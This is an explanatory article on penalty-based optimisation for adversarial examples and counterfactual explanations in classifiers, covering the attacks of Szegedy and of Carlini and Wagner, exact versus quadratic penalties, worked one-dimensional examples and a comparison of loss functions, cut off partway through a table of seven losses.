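# Penalty methods for finding adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

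## What are adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, and what must a search for them satisfy?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning model assigns it to the wrong class. A counterfactual explanation uses the same kind of change to tell a person which values in their case would have led the model to a different output. The first idea comes from research on image recognition and its security, and the second from a debate about European data-protection law, but both are computed in largely the same way.

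The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added faint, carefully chosen noise to it, changing each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The two photographs look identical to a human, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered pictures of assorted objects so that a classifier labelled them ostriches.

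The usual example of a counterfactual explanation involves a loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagine an applicant who is refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and told that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant learns how the model's output depends on one fact about them, but nothing about the inside of the model. Ideally the explanation changes as little as possible, because it is of little use to hear that an income of £200,000 would presumably also have secured the loan.

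### Classifiers and input gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and outputs one class from a fixed list. The input is a vector of numbers $x$. For a greyscale picture these are the brightnesses of the pixels, scaled to lie between 0 and 1; for a loan application they might be income, age and existing debt. A neural network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit $Z(x)_i$, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

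$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The predicted label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves order, so this is also the class with the highest logit. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier outputs the first class.

Training usually measures how wrong the probabilities are with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired class. In the example, it is 0.41 if the desired class is the first and 1.41 if it is the second. During training, an optimiser computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights, the millions of internal numbers that determine its outputs, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this process is called gradient descent.

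One can also hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the input. The resulting input gradient has one entry per pixel or feature, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, computes this one efficiently too. Wachter and colleagues introduce their method this way, writing down a training objective and then a related one in which the weights are fixed and the input varies. Computing the input gradient this way requires access to the model's internals, or at least to its gradients, a setting that security researchers call "white-box".

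### The problem that both searches share

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the attacker's task as a constrained problem. Given an input $x$ and a target class $t$, find the changed input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; D(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x') = t \quad \text{and} \quad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $D$ is a distance, $n$ is the number of values in the input, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its valid range. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) defines a counterfactual explanation in the same form, with a "cost" in place of the distance. Other versions differ mainly in what counts as valid. For example, *PACE* (2026), a method for generating plausible counterfactuals, replaces the pixel range with a set of inputs that rules from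 the application area allow. Wachter and colleagues described a minimal adversarial change as "a counterfactual by a different name", provided that the distance is suitable.

A search succeeds when the model assigns $x'$ the target class. The counterfactual literature calls this validity and reports it as a percentage. For instance, *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) defines it as the share of generated counterfactuals that the model puts in the intended class. The term can mislead, since a "valid" counterfactual may still describe a person who could not exist.

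The formula above is the targeted version, in which the searcher picks the class in advance. An untargeted search accepts any class other than the original one, so its condition is $C(x') \neq C(x)$ for an input that the model labels correctly. The smallest untargeted change is the smallest of the targeted changes across all the wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner therefore treat untargeted search as a quicker but often less accurate substitute for trying every target and keeping the nearest result. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine the two by aiming some runs at a particular class only to steer the search, while accepting any misclassification found along the way. For a lender with two possible answers, the two versions are the same.

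What "smallest" means depends on the distance. Most work uses a norm of the change $\delta = x' - x$, from the family

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this adds up the absolute changes, and with $p = 2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the limit for large $p$ and equals the largest single change. The L0 "norm", which strictly is not one, counts how many entries changed at all. Two ways of altering a four-pixel image show how far these measures can disagree:

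| Change $\delta$ | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first change is smaller under L0 and L1, and the second is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. Minimising L0 or L1 tends to produce large changes to a few entries, while minimising L-infinity produces slight changes to nearly all of them. An attacker who wants to escape notice may well prefer slight changes to many entries. Such changes make a poor explanation, because nobody can act on advice to alter forty things by one per cent each, and Wachter and colleagues criticise the attack literature for this. None of the norms is the single right one. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such metric perfectly captures what people perceive as similar, and Artelt and colleagues note that many counterfactual toolboxes default to a p-norm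 even though the real effort a change requires varies between applications.

### Why gradient descent cannot use the class condition

Two conditions restrict the search, and they behave very differently. Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives refusal a fixed logit of 0 and approval a logit equal to the income in thousands of pounds minus 45. At £30,000 the approval logit is −15 and the label is "refuse". At £31,000 the logit rises to −14, but the label stays "refuse", as it does for every income below £45,000. The label is constant on either side of that threshold, so its derivative with respect to income is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

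The same holds for a network with thousands of inputs. The predicted label divides the space of inputs into regions and is constant inside each of them. The boundaries between regions take up no volume, so the gradient of the label is zero almost everywhere and gives an optimiser no direction to follow. The distance is already at its minimum when $x' = x$, so gradient descent on the distance alone would return the original input, whose class has not changed. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, give this as the reason for replacing the condition on the label with one on the logits. In the toy model, the approval logit rises by one for every extra thousand pounds, so its gradient does give a direction.

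The valid range is much easier to enforce. After each step, one can clip the result by setting every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. This gives the valid input nearest to the step's result and requires no pass through the model.

Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from step to step, because it changes the input in a way the optimiser doesn't account for. Clipping also doesn't ensure whole numbers. When Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals to a model that predicts law students' grades, the data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Clipping would have changed −0.4 to 0 but left 0.3 as it was. They instead ran the search twice, once with the variable held at 0 and once at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input.

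### Smallest change or fixed budget

There is a second way to pose the attacker's problem, and much of the literature on robustness uses it. A minimum-norm attack solves the problem above: it looks for the smallest change that causes misclassification. A fixed-budget attack starts from a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change and looks for the most damaging change within it:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x + \delta, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

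where $y$ is the correct class and $L$ is a loss such as cross-entropy.

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which treats the loss as a linear function of the input near $x$. Under an L-infinity limit, the best attack on this approximation changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of its entry in the input gradient: $x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$. This requires only one gradient, and with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on images of handwritten digits it raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. A targeted attack instead subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the gradient of the target's loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient for each step and then moving the result back to the nearest point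 within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

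Moving back to the nearest permitted point is called projection, and it works here because the permitted set has a simple shape. For an L-infinity limit, projection clips each entry of $\delta$ to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. For an L2 limit, it shrinks $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ if $\delta$ is longer. Projection for an L1 limit has no such closed formula, as Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, but specialised procedures exist for it.

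The set of inputs that a network labels $t$ is harder to project onto, because its shape depends on all the network's weights and no formula gives its nearest point. The valid point of that set nearest to $x$ is by definition the solution of the constrained problem, so finding it by projection would already solve the problem. A general shortcut is unlikely. In their survey of complexity results, Artelt and colleagues find that computing optimal counterfactuals is hard for ensembles and for most single models, except monotonic classifiers, decision trees and decision diagrams. Most of those results concern discrete features, so they do not transfer directly to images.

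The two formulations are still closely related. If one could solve the fixed-budget problem perfectly, with a loss that is highest where the model errs, the attack would fail at every budget below the minimum distance and succeed at every budget above it, so trying different budgets would locate the minimum. In the loan example, a rise of £10,000 fails and one of £20,000 works, then £12,500 fails and £17,500 works, and further trials narrow the interval around £15,000. In this sense, Rony and colleagues call the minimum-norm problem equivalent to solving the fixed-budget problem for every $\varepsilon$, and therefore more general and more difficult. The argument is weaker in practice because real attacks are imperfect. The fast gradient sign method computes its direction once, at $x$, so a larger $\varepsilon$ only moves further along the same line, and the method will miss a closer adversarial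 example in another direction however finely one varies the budget.

The minimum distances for a set of images also determine how many attacks a model withstands at any budget. If the nearest adversarial examples to three correctly classified images lie at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the model withstands attack on two of the three at a budget of 0.4 and on one at 0.6. Scionis and colleagues argue that evaluations should report the whole curve of robustness against budget, because a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. When they varied the L2 budget for defended models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 17 of the defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. A curve measured with an attack can overstate the model's robustness, because the size of the change the attack finds is only an upper bound on the minimum distance.

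Penalty methods take on the minimum-norm problem by dropping the class condition and adding to the distance a differentiable loss $f$, which falls as $x'$ approaches the target class, multiplied by a penalty weight $c > 0$:

$$\min_{x' \in [0,1]^n} \; D(x, x') + c \cdot f(x')$$

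## How does a penalty replace the constraint, and when is the result exact?

The weighted sum comes from the same 2013 paper that gave adversarial examples their name. Szegedy and colleagues started from the constrained problem, with the L2 norm as the distance, and judged it too hard to solve exactly in general. They approximated it by minimising

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x + r,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

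where $r$ is the change to the image and the loss is the classifier's own, for instance cross-entropy with the target class as the desired answer. The procedure has two loops, and most later penalty methods share this structure. An inner loop minimises the weighted sum at one value of $c$, and an outer loop changes $c$ and runs the inner loop again.

### The L-BFGS attack

For the inner loop, Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients to choose better steps than plain gradient descent. A box-constrained variant keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, used the same algorithm and explain that it is practical here because the problem is much smaller than training a network. Training can involve hundreds of millions of weights, but an attack has only as many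 variables as the input has values, which is 784 for a small picture of a handwritten digit and 146,523 for the largest images they attacked.

The formula puts $c$ on the distance, but the paper's line search for the "minimum" positive $c$ at which the result has the target class makes sense if $c$ multiplies the loss instead. With $c$ on the distance, a sufficiently small value leaves almost nothing but the loss, so the search would succeed at every such value and return needlessly large changes. Tabacof and Valle describe their weight as multiplying the loss. At zero the distortion vanishes and the attack fails, so they look for the lowest value that still succeeds. In the form $D + c \cdot f$, a weight $w$ on the distance becomes $c = 1/w$.

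Why look for the smallest successful weight? Suppose that $x_1$ minimises the weighted sum at weight $c_1$ and $x_2$ minimises it at a larger weight $c_2$. Write $D_1, f_1$ and $D_2, f_2$ for their distances and losses. Each point is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

$$D_1 + c_1 f_1 \le D_2 + c_1 f_2, \qquad D_2 + c_2 f_2 \le D_1 + c_2 f_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(c_2 - c_1)(f_2 - f_1) \le 0$, so $f_2 \le f_1$. The first inequality then gives $D_1 \le D_2$. Raising the weight therefore never raises the loss or shortens the distance. Among the weights that succeed, the smallest gives the closest result. This assumes that the inner loop finds the true minimum each time.

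Szegedy and colleagues tested the attack on six classifiers of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The average change that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. These figures are root-mean-square changes per pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Multiplying them by 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784), gives L2 norms of about 1.6 to 3.9. The lowest figure is for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The highest is for a linear classifier deliberately trained with an extreme penalty on large weights, which already misclassified 21.2% of its training images. Random noise of comparable size causes far fewer errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused none in the 100-unit network. On AlexNet, a much larger network for photographs, the average change over 64 examples was only 0.0065.

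Each classifier's examples were also tested on the other five. Examples for the 100-unit network fooled a similar network with 200-unit layers only 6.6% of the time, while those for the heavily penalised linear classifier, which contain larger changes, fooled the 200-unit network 47% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect, because a search for small changes stops close to one classifier's boundary, and another's may lie a little farther out.

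Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the penalty method would find the exact solution, the smallest possible change, for convex losses but only an approximation for neural networks. (A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph.) Carlini and Wagner made a stronger claim about their own version, $D + c \cdot f$. They called it equivalent to the constrained problem, in the sense that some $c > 0$ gives both problems the same optimal solution. Both statements are about the true minimiser of the weighted sum, whether or not an algorithm finds it, and whether each holds depends on the loss.

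### One dimension, three losses

Suppose an input has a single adjustable number $\delta$ and the distance is $D = \delta^2$. The logit margin is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it is negative when the target class has the highest logit. Suppose this margin is $2 - \delta$. If ties count as success, the classifier outputs the target class once $\delta$ reaches 2, so the constrained problem's solution is $\delta = 2$.

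Three penalties suggest themselves. The hinge equals the margin while the margin is positive and zero afterwards. The squared hinge is its square. Cross-entropy with two classes works out as $\log(1 + e^{2-\delta})$. Minimising $\delta^2$ plus $c$ times each of these gives the following values of $\delta$:

| Weight $c$ | Hinge | Squared hinge | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
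| 2 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.68 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 4.35 |

With the hinge, the derivative of the weighted sum is $2\delta - c$ on the failing side, so the minimum is at $\delta = c/2$ when $c$ is below 4. At $c = 4$ the minimum reaches the boundary, $\delta = 2$. Beyond the boundary the hinge is zero and only the distance term remains, so the minimum stays at exactly 2 for any larger $c$.

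With the squared hinge, setting the derivative to zero gives $2\delta = 2c(2 - \delta)$, and hence

$$\delta = \frac{2c}{1+c}$$

The shortfall is $2/(1+c)$. It shrinks as the weight $c$ grows but never reaches zero, because at the boundary the squared penalty has slope zero while the distance has slope 4.

Cross-entropy has no flat part, so the loss keeps falling as the target class wins by a larger margin. The minimum lies on the boundary at $c = 8$, where the slope of the loss is one half and $8 \times \tfrac12 = 4$ balances the slope of the distance. At $c = 16$ the minimum is about a third farther from the original input than the boundary is, and at $c = 100$ it is more than twice as far.

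The number 4 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the minimum distance rises as the requirement becomes stricter. If the target had to win by a small amount $s$, the minimum distance would be $(2+s)^2 = 4 + 4s + s^2$, which grows at a rate of 4 at $s = 0$. With a hinge weight of at least 4, falling short of the requirement adds at least as much to the penalty as it takes off the distance.

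The multiplier depends on whether the distance is squared. If $D$ is $|\delta|$ instead of $\delta^2$, the multiplier is 1. With the hinge, the minimum then stays at $\delta = 0$ when $c$ is below 1 and jumps to 2 when $c$ is above 1. Szegedy and colleagues used the plain norm in their penalised problem, whereas Carlini and Wagner square the L2 norm in their attack, so a weight from one formulation can't be used in the other without conversion.

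### Exact and quadratic penalties

The hinge and squared hinge in the first two columns of the table are known in optimisation theory as an exact penalty and a quadratic penalty, respectively. Minimising an objective with an exact penalty solves the constrained problem at some finite weight, whereas a quadratic penalty generally meets the constraint only as the weight tends to infinity. Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* covers the theory of both.

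The chapter proves that if the quadratic penalty is minimised globally at every weight and the weights grow without limit, any point the minimisers converge to is a global solution of the constrained problem. At a finite weight, the remaining violation is roughly proportional to the multiplier divided by the weight. The textbook's example minimises $x_1 + x_2$ on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$, where the solution is $(-1, -1)$. With a weight of 1, the quadratic penalty gives roughly $(-1.1, -1.1)$. A penalty on the absolute violation gives exactly $(-1, -1)$ at every weight above 0.5, the size of the multiplier. In general, the absolute-value penalty has a local minimum at any strict local solution that satisfies the usual first-order conditions, provided the weight exceeds the largest multiplier. For a single inequality constraint, such as a non-positive logit margin, this penalty is the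 hinge.

Large weights also make the weighted sum much steeper across the boundary than along it, and quasi-Newton algorithms such as L-BFGS often perform poorly on such functions. The augmented Lagrangian, which Rony and colleagues later adapted to attacks, avoids ever larger weights by estimating the multiplier during the run.

Nocedal and Wright show that a penalty cannot be both smooth and exact if it is zero when the constraint holds and never negative. At a solution on the boundary, such a penalty is at its minimum, so if it is smooth, its slope there is zero. The solution can then minimise the weighted sum only if the slope of the distance is also zero. For the squared L2 distance, this happens only at the original input, which does not have the target class. Minimising the sum with a smooth penalty of this type therefore always stops short of the smallest adversarial change. The argument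 does not apply to cross-entropy, which keeps falling past the boundary, but the minimiser then lies on the boundary only at one particular weight.

The kink in an exact penalty makes the weighted sum harder to minimize. In the example with $c = 10$, the slope of the weighted sum is −6 just below $\delta = 2$ and +4 just above it. Gradient descent with a fixed step size therefore jumps back and forth across the boundary instead of settling on it, so the steps have to shrink, or the program has to save the closest successful point it has found.

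*ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) searches for counterfactual explanations of models that output only a predicted label. It fits a smooth score to the labels, with 0.5 as the decision threshold, and adds the weighted absolute difference between the score and 0.5 to the distance. It then lets the weight grow towards infinity, as a quadratic penalty would require, although an absolute-value penalty can be exact at a finite weight. If the score in the one-dimensional example is the target's probability, its slope at the boundary is one quarter, and the penalty is exact from $c = 16$ onwards.

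### A successful minimiser of the hinge solves the problem

The textbook result is local, but for the hinge there is a global statement with a very short proof. Let $f$ be the hinge of the logit margin, which is zero when the target class wins or ties and positive otherwise. Suppose that $\hat{x}$ is a global minimiser of $D + c \cdot f$ over the valid inputs at some weight $c$, and that it succeeds. Let $x'$ be any other valid input that succeeds. Then

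$$D(x, \hat{x}) = D(x, \hat{x}) + c \cdot f(\hat{x}) \;\le\; D(x, x') + c \cdot f(x') = D(x, x')$$

The two equalities hold because the hinge is zero at both points, and the inequality holds because $\hat{x}$ is a minimiser. No successful input is closer than $\hat{x}$, so $\hat{x}$ solves the constrained problem. The argument holds even if the network, the loss and the distance are non-convex or discontinuous.

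Hugh Everett made a similar observation about Lagrange multipliers in his 1963 paper *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. The method may fail to find a solution, but it is "fail-safe" because any solution it does find is correct. For a general loss $f$, the same reasoning shows only that a global minimiser $\hat{x}$ of the weighted sum is the closest of all valid inputs whose loss is no higher than $f(\hat{x})$. With the hinge, a loss of zero means success, so a minimiser with zero loss solves the original problem. With another loss, the minimiser may solve a problem with a different limit on the loss.

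The proof starts from a minimiser that succeeds, and it does not guarantee that any weight produces one. Write $D^*$ for the distance of the true solution. That solution minimises the weighted sum exactly when no failing input does better, which means that

$$c \;\ge\; \frac{D^* - D(x, x')}{f(x')} \quad \text{for every valid } x' \text{ that fails}$$

The numerator is the distance saved by failing, and the denominator is the size of the failure. A finite weight suffices if and only if this ratio stays bounded. At any weight strictly above the bound, every failing input has a higher penalised objective than the best successful input, so every global minimiser succeeds. In the one-dimensional example the ratio is $(4 - \delta^2)/(2 - \delta) = 2 + \delta$, which approaches 4 as $\delta$ approaches the boundary at 2, giving the same threshold as before.

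Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, proves that some finite weight makes a point a local minimum of the penalised problem if and only if the constrained problem is "calm" at that point. Calm means that small violations of the constraint near the point can lower the objective by at most a fixed multiple of their size.

Calmness can fail when the margin levels off just as it reaches zero. For example, the margin $(2 - \delta)^3$ changes sign at the same place as $2 - \delta$ but has zero slope there, so its hinge is no longer exact at any weight. The minimum lies near 1.89 at $c = 100$ and near 1.99 at $c = 10{,}000$, still short of 2. Such cases are exceptional. Burke cites a theorem of Clarke's which implies that, under mild conditions, almost every small shift in the required margin gives a calm problem.

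The condition always holds for many image classifiers, including networks that combine linear layers with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the box of valid images into finitely many flat-sided cells, and its logits are linear functions of the input within each cell. A linear function cannot level off as it approaches zero, so the ratio stays bounded for the L1, L2, L-infinity and squared L2 norms. A finite exact weight therefore exists if some valid image has the target class.

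Carlini and Wagner's claim of equivalence is therefore correct for the hinge on the logits, the loss they preferred after comparing seven, and for the ReLU networks they concentrate on. It is too strong in general, because they make it for any function that is at most zero exactly when the input has the target class. This includes smooth and signed functions for which a suitable weight may not exist. One of the losses they list, based on cross-entropy, does not even meet that definition with more than two classes.

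### Convex losses and a third class

Szegedy and colleagues' claim about convex losses is sound for two classes. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state in *Position*, a paper on fixed penalties in deep learning, that if the objective and the constraint function are both convex, and a Lagrange multiplier exists at the solution, then the solution also minimises the weighted sum with the multiplier as its weight. For a linear classifier with two classes, cross-entropy is convex in the input, and the target class is at least as probable as the other exactly when the cross-entropy is at most $\log 2$. Reaching the target class is therefore the same constraint as bringing the loss down to $\log 2$, and minimising the weighted sum with the right weight solves the constrained problem, as happened at $c = 8$ in the table.

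With three classes, the two constraints differ. Consider a linear classifier and a change with two components, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Let the target's logit minus the first rival's be $r_1 - 1$, and the target's logit minus the second rival's be $r_2 + 0.5$. With no change, the target loses to the first rival by 1 and beats the second by 0.5. It wins overall when $r_1 \ge 1$ and $r_2 \ge -0.5$. The closest such point is $(1, 0)$, at a distance of 1, because the target has to overtake only the first rival and already beats the second.

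Cross-entropy for this classifier is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,1 - r_1} + e^{-0.5 - r_2}\right)$$

and it does not ignore the second rival. An increase in $r_2$ lowers that rival's probability and so lowers the loss, although the target is already ahead of it. Setting the derivatives of $r_1^2 + r_2^2$ plus $c$ times the loss to zero and dividing one equation by the other removes the weight:

$$\frac{r_2}{r_1} = e^{\,r_1 - r_2 - 1.5}$$

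For every weight $c$, the minimiser lies on this curve. The classifier starts to predict the target class where the curve crosses $r_1 = 1$, which requires $r_2 e^{r_2} = e^{-0.5}$, or $r_2 \approx 0.405$. This happens at a weight of about 4.8 and a distance of about 1.079, which is about 8% farther than necessary. Smaller weights don't reach the target class and larger ones give larger changes, so no choice of $c$ recovers $(1, 0)$, even though the loss is convex and the inner loop can find its minimum exactly.

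The 8% follows from Everett's principle. The point $(1, 0.405)$ is the closest one with a cross-entropy of at most 0.877. The true solution, $(1, 0)$, lies outside that region because its cross-entropy is 0.958. The target ties with the first rival at both points, but its probability is 0.42 at $(1, 0.405)$ and 0.38 at $(1, 0)$. No single threshold on the target's probability separates success from failure, because with three classes 0.38 can be enough to win, while 0.45 loses to a rival with 0.5. The hinge depends only on the target's margin over its strongest rival. Its minimiser is $(c/2, 0)$ for weights $c$ below 2 and exactly $(1, 0)$ for weights of 2 or more.

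Three of the six MNIST classifiers in the 2013 experiments were linear, with ten classes each, so they fall under the convex case that Szegedy and colleagues had in mind. If the attack used cross-entropy on them, their average distortions of 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14 may exceed the true minima even though the inner problem was convex. For a linear classifier with a target class and the L2 norm, one can avoid this issue by solving the constrained problem directly. The problem is then to find the nearest point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, which standard quadratic programming solvers can do exactly.

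With a linear model, the problem is convex if the target class is fixed in advance, but Tabacof and Valle point out that the untargeted problem is not. The inputs a linear classifier assigns to the original class form a region with flat sides and no dents, and an untargeted attack looks for the nearest way out. Each side may have its own locally nearest exit, so a search that heads for one can miss a closer one. Trying every target in turn replaces the untargeted problem with a series of convex ones. They considered this too much computation for datasets with hundreds of classes and chose their targets at random.

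### What non-convexity adds

Two further difficulties arise in a deep network, where the margin is not a convex function of the input. The first affects the minimiser itself, but only for signed or smooth losses. The second is that gradient descent may not find the minimiser, whichever loss is used.

A margin with a steep drop shows both. $D$ is still $\delta^2$, and the margin again starts at 2. It falls by half a unit per unit of $\delta$ until it reaches 1 at $\delta = 2$, then by ten units per unit of $\delta$ until it reaches −3 at $\delta = 2.4$, and stays at −3 after that. The margin crosses zero at $\delta = 2.1$, so the true minimum of $D$ is $2.1^2 = 4.41$.

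The first choice of loss is the margin itself, without a cutoff at zero. This signed loss becomes negative once the target class wins, and it keeps falling as confidence in that class grows. When the weight $c$ is small, the minimum of $\delta^2 + c \cdot \text{margin}$ lies on the gentle slope, at $\delta = c/4$. At $c \approx 1.17$ it jumps from 0.29 to 2.4, the foot of the cliff. No weight gives 2.1, because any weight large enough to move the minimum down the cliff moves it all the way to the foot.

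The jump is visible on the trade-off curve, which plots the smallest distance that achieves each level of the margin. In this example the curve climbs quickly from 0 at a margin of 2 to 4 at a margin of 1, then rises only slightly, to 5.76 at a margin of −3. Minimising a weighted sum of distance and margin is equivalent to sliding a straight line of fixed slope upwards until it first touches the curve. The line can touch only points on the lower convex hull, which has the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the curve. Here the hull runs almost straight from the beginning of the climb to the far end, and the point at margin zero lies well above it.

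The height of that point above the string is the duality gap. For any weight $c \ge 0$, the minimum of distance plus $c$ times the signed margin is a lower bound on the true minimum distance, because every successful input has a margin of at most zero. Optimization Lab's *Duality*, a set of lecture notes, proves this for constrained problems in general. In the cliff example, the best lower bound is 2.25 and the true minimum is 4.41, so the gap is 2.16. In the first one-dimensional example, the best bound equaled the true minimum of 4, so there was no gap.

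Ramirez and colleagues use the same geometry to argue against fixed penalties in deep learning. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a set level. Every weight below 1 gives a point that breaks the constraint, and every weight above 1 gives a point that satisfies it by far more than required. Even the correct Lagrange multiplier doesn't give the constrained minimum. They add that checking in advance for such a dent in the trade-off curve would mean solving the constrained problem first. They are criticising weights on the constraint function itself, and they explicitly exempt classical penalties, which apply only when the constraint is violated.

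The hinge is in the exempt class, and it solves the cliff example. The ratio from the previous proof peaks at about 2.38, and for any weight above that the global minimum is at exactly 2.1. The multiplier at the solution is only 0.42 because the margin is steep there. In a non-convex problem, a weight equal to the multiplier is enough to make the solution a local minimum, but making it the global minimum can take a considerably larger weight.

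Cross-entropy gives no such guarantee, even with only two classes. As its weight rises, the global minimum jumps from about 0.6 to about 2.27 at $c \approx 2.8$ and misses the boundary by 8%. The trade-off curve with cross-entropy in place of the margin also has a dent, and the right answer lies in it, so that answer is not the global minimum at any weight.

Gradient descent can add another error by stopping at a local minimum. With the hinge loss and a weight of 2.4, the global minimum is at $\delta = 2.1$, but descent from the original input, $\delta = 0$, stops at $\delta = 0.6$. There the loss slopes gently, and its weighted gradient cancels the gradient of the distance. Descent reaches the steep part of the loss only if the weight is above 8. It then continues to 2.1, and because the hinge penalty is exact, the larger weight doesn't move the minimum. Cross-entropy needs a weight of about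 11 to reach the same steep part, and a weight that large carries the search to 2.4, 14% too far.

Even with the hinge, a large weight can lead the search to adversarial examples that are farther from the original input than necessary. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on MNIST with the hinge and weights from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded with weights below 0.1. It always succeeded with weights above 1, but the adversarial examples became more distant as the weight grew. Once the weight of an exact penalty has passed the threshold, increasing it further does not move the global minimiser, so the extra distance must come from the optimiser. Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that a large weight makes the first steps greedy, so they follow the direction that lowers the loss fastest even if a shorter route to the target class lies elsewhere.

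Descent can also end at a point that violates the constraint however large the penalty weight is. If the margin has a local minimum above zero, the hinge has one at the same point, and a larger weight only keeps the search closer to that point. Nocedal and Wright call this an infeasible stationary point and show that penalty methods can converge to one. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no adversarial example exists nearby.

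Carlini and Wagner run gradient descent from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from the original image to the closest adversarial example found so far. Using several starting points lowers the risk of ending in a poor local minimum, but it can't prove that no closer example exists, however many are tried.

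## Which classification loss works best as the penalty?

Szegedy and colleagues used the classifier's own training loss as the penalty. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses, $f_1$ to $f_7$, including cross-entropy. They required that $f(x') \le 0$ exactly when the classifier outputs the target class $t$, so that they could replace the condition on the label with one on a differentiable function. As printed, three of the seven losses do not meet this requirement.

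### The seven losses

In the table, $F_i$ and $Z_i$ are the probability and the logit of class $i$ at the changed input, and $(u)^+$ equals $u$ when $u$ is positive and zero otherwise. Softplus, $\log(1 + e^u)$, is a smooth approximation to $(u)^+$ that equals $\log 2$ at $u = 0$.

| Loss | Formula as printed | Zero or negative when |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $1 - \mathrm{loss}_{F,t}$ | $F_t \le 0.37$ |
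| $f_2$ | $(\max_{i \ne t} F_i - F_t)^+$ | the target wins or ties |
| $f_3$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \ne t} F_i - F_t) - \log 2$ | the target wins or ties |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | $F_t \ge 0.5$ |
| $f_5$ | $-\log(2F_t - 2)$ | never (undefined) |
| $f_6$ | $(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i - Z_t)^+$ | the target wins or ties |
| $f_7$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i - Z_t) - \log 2$ | the target wins or ties |

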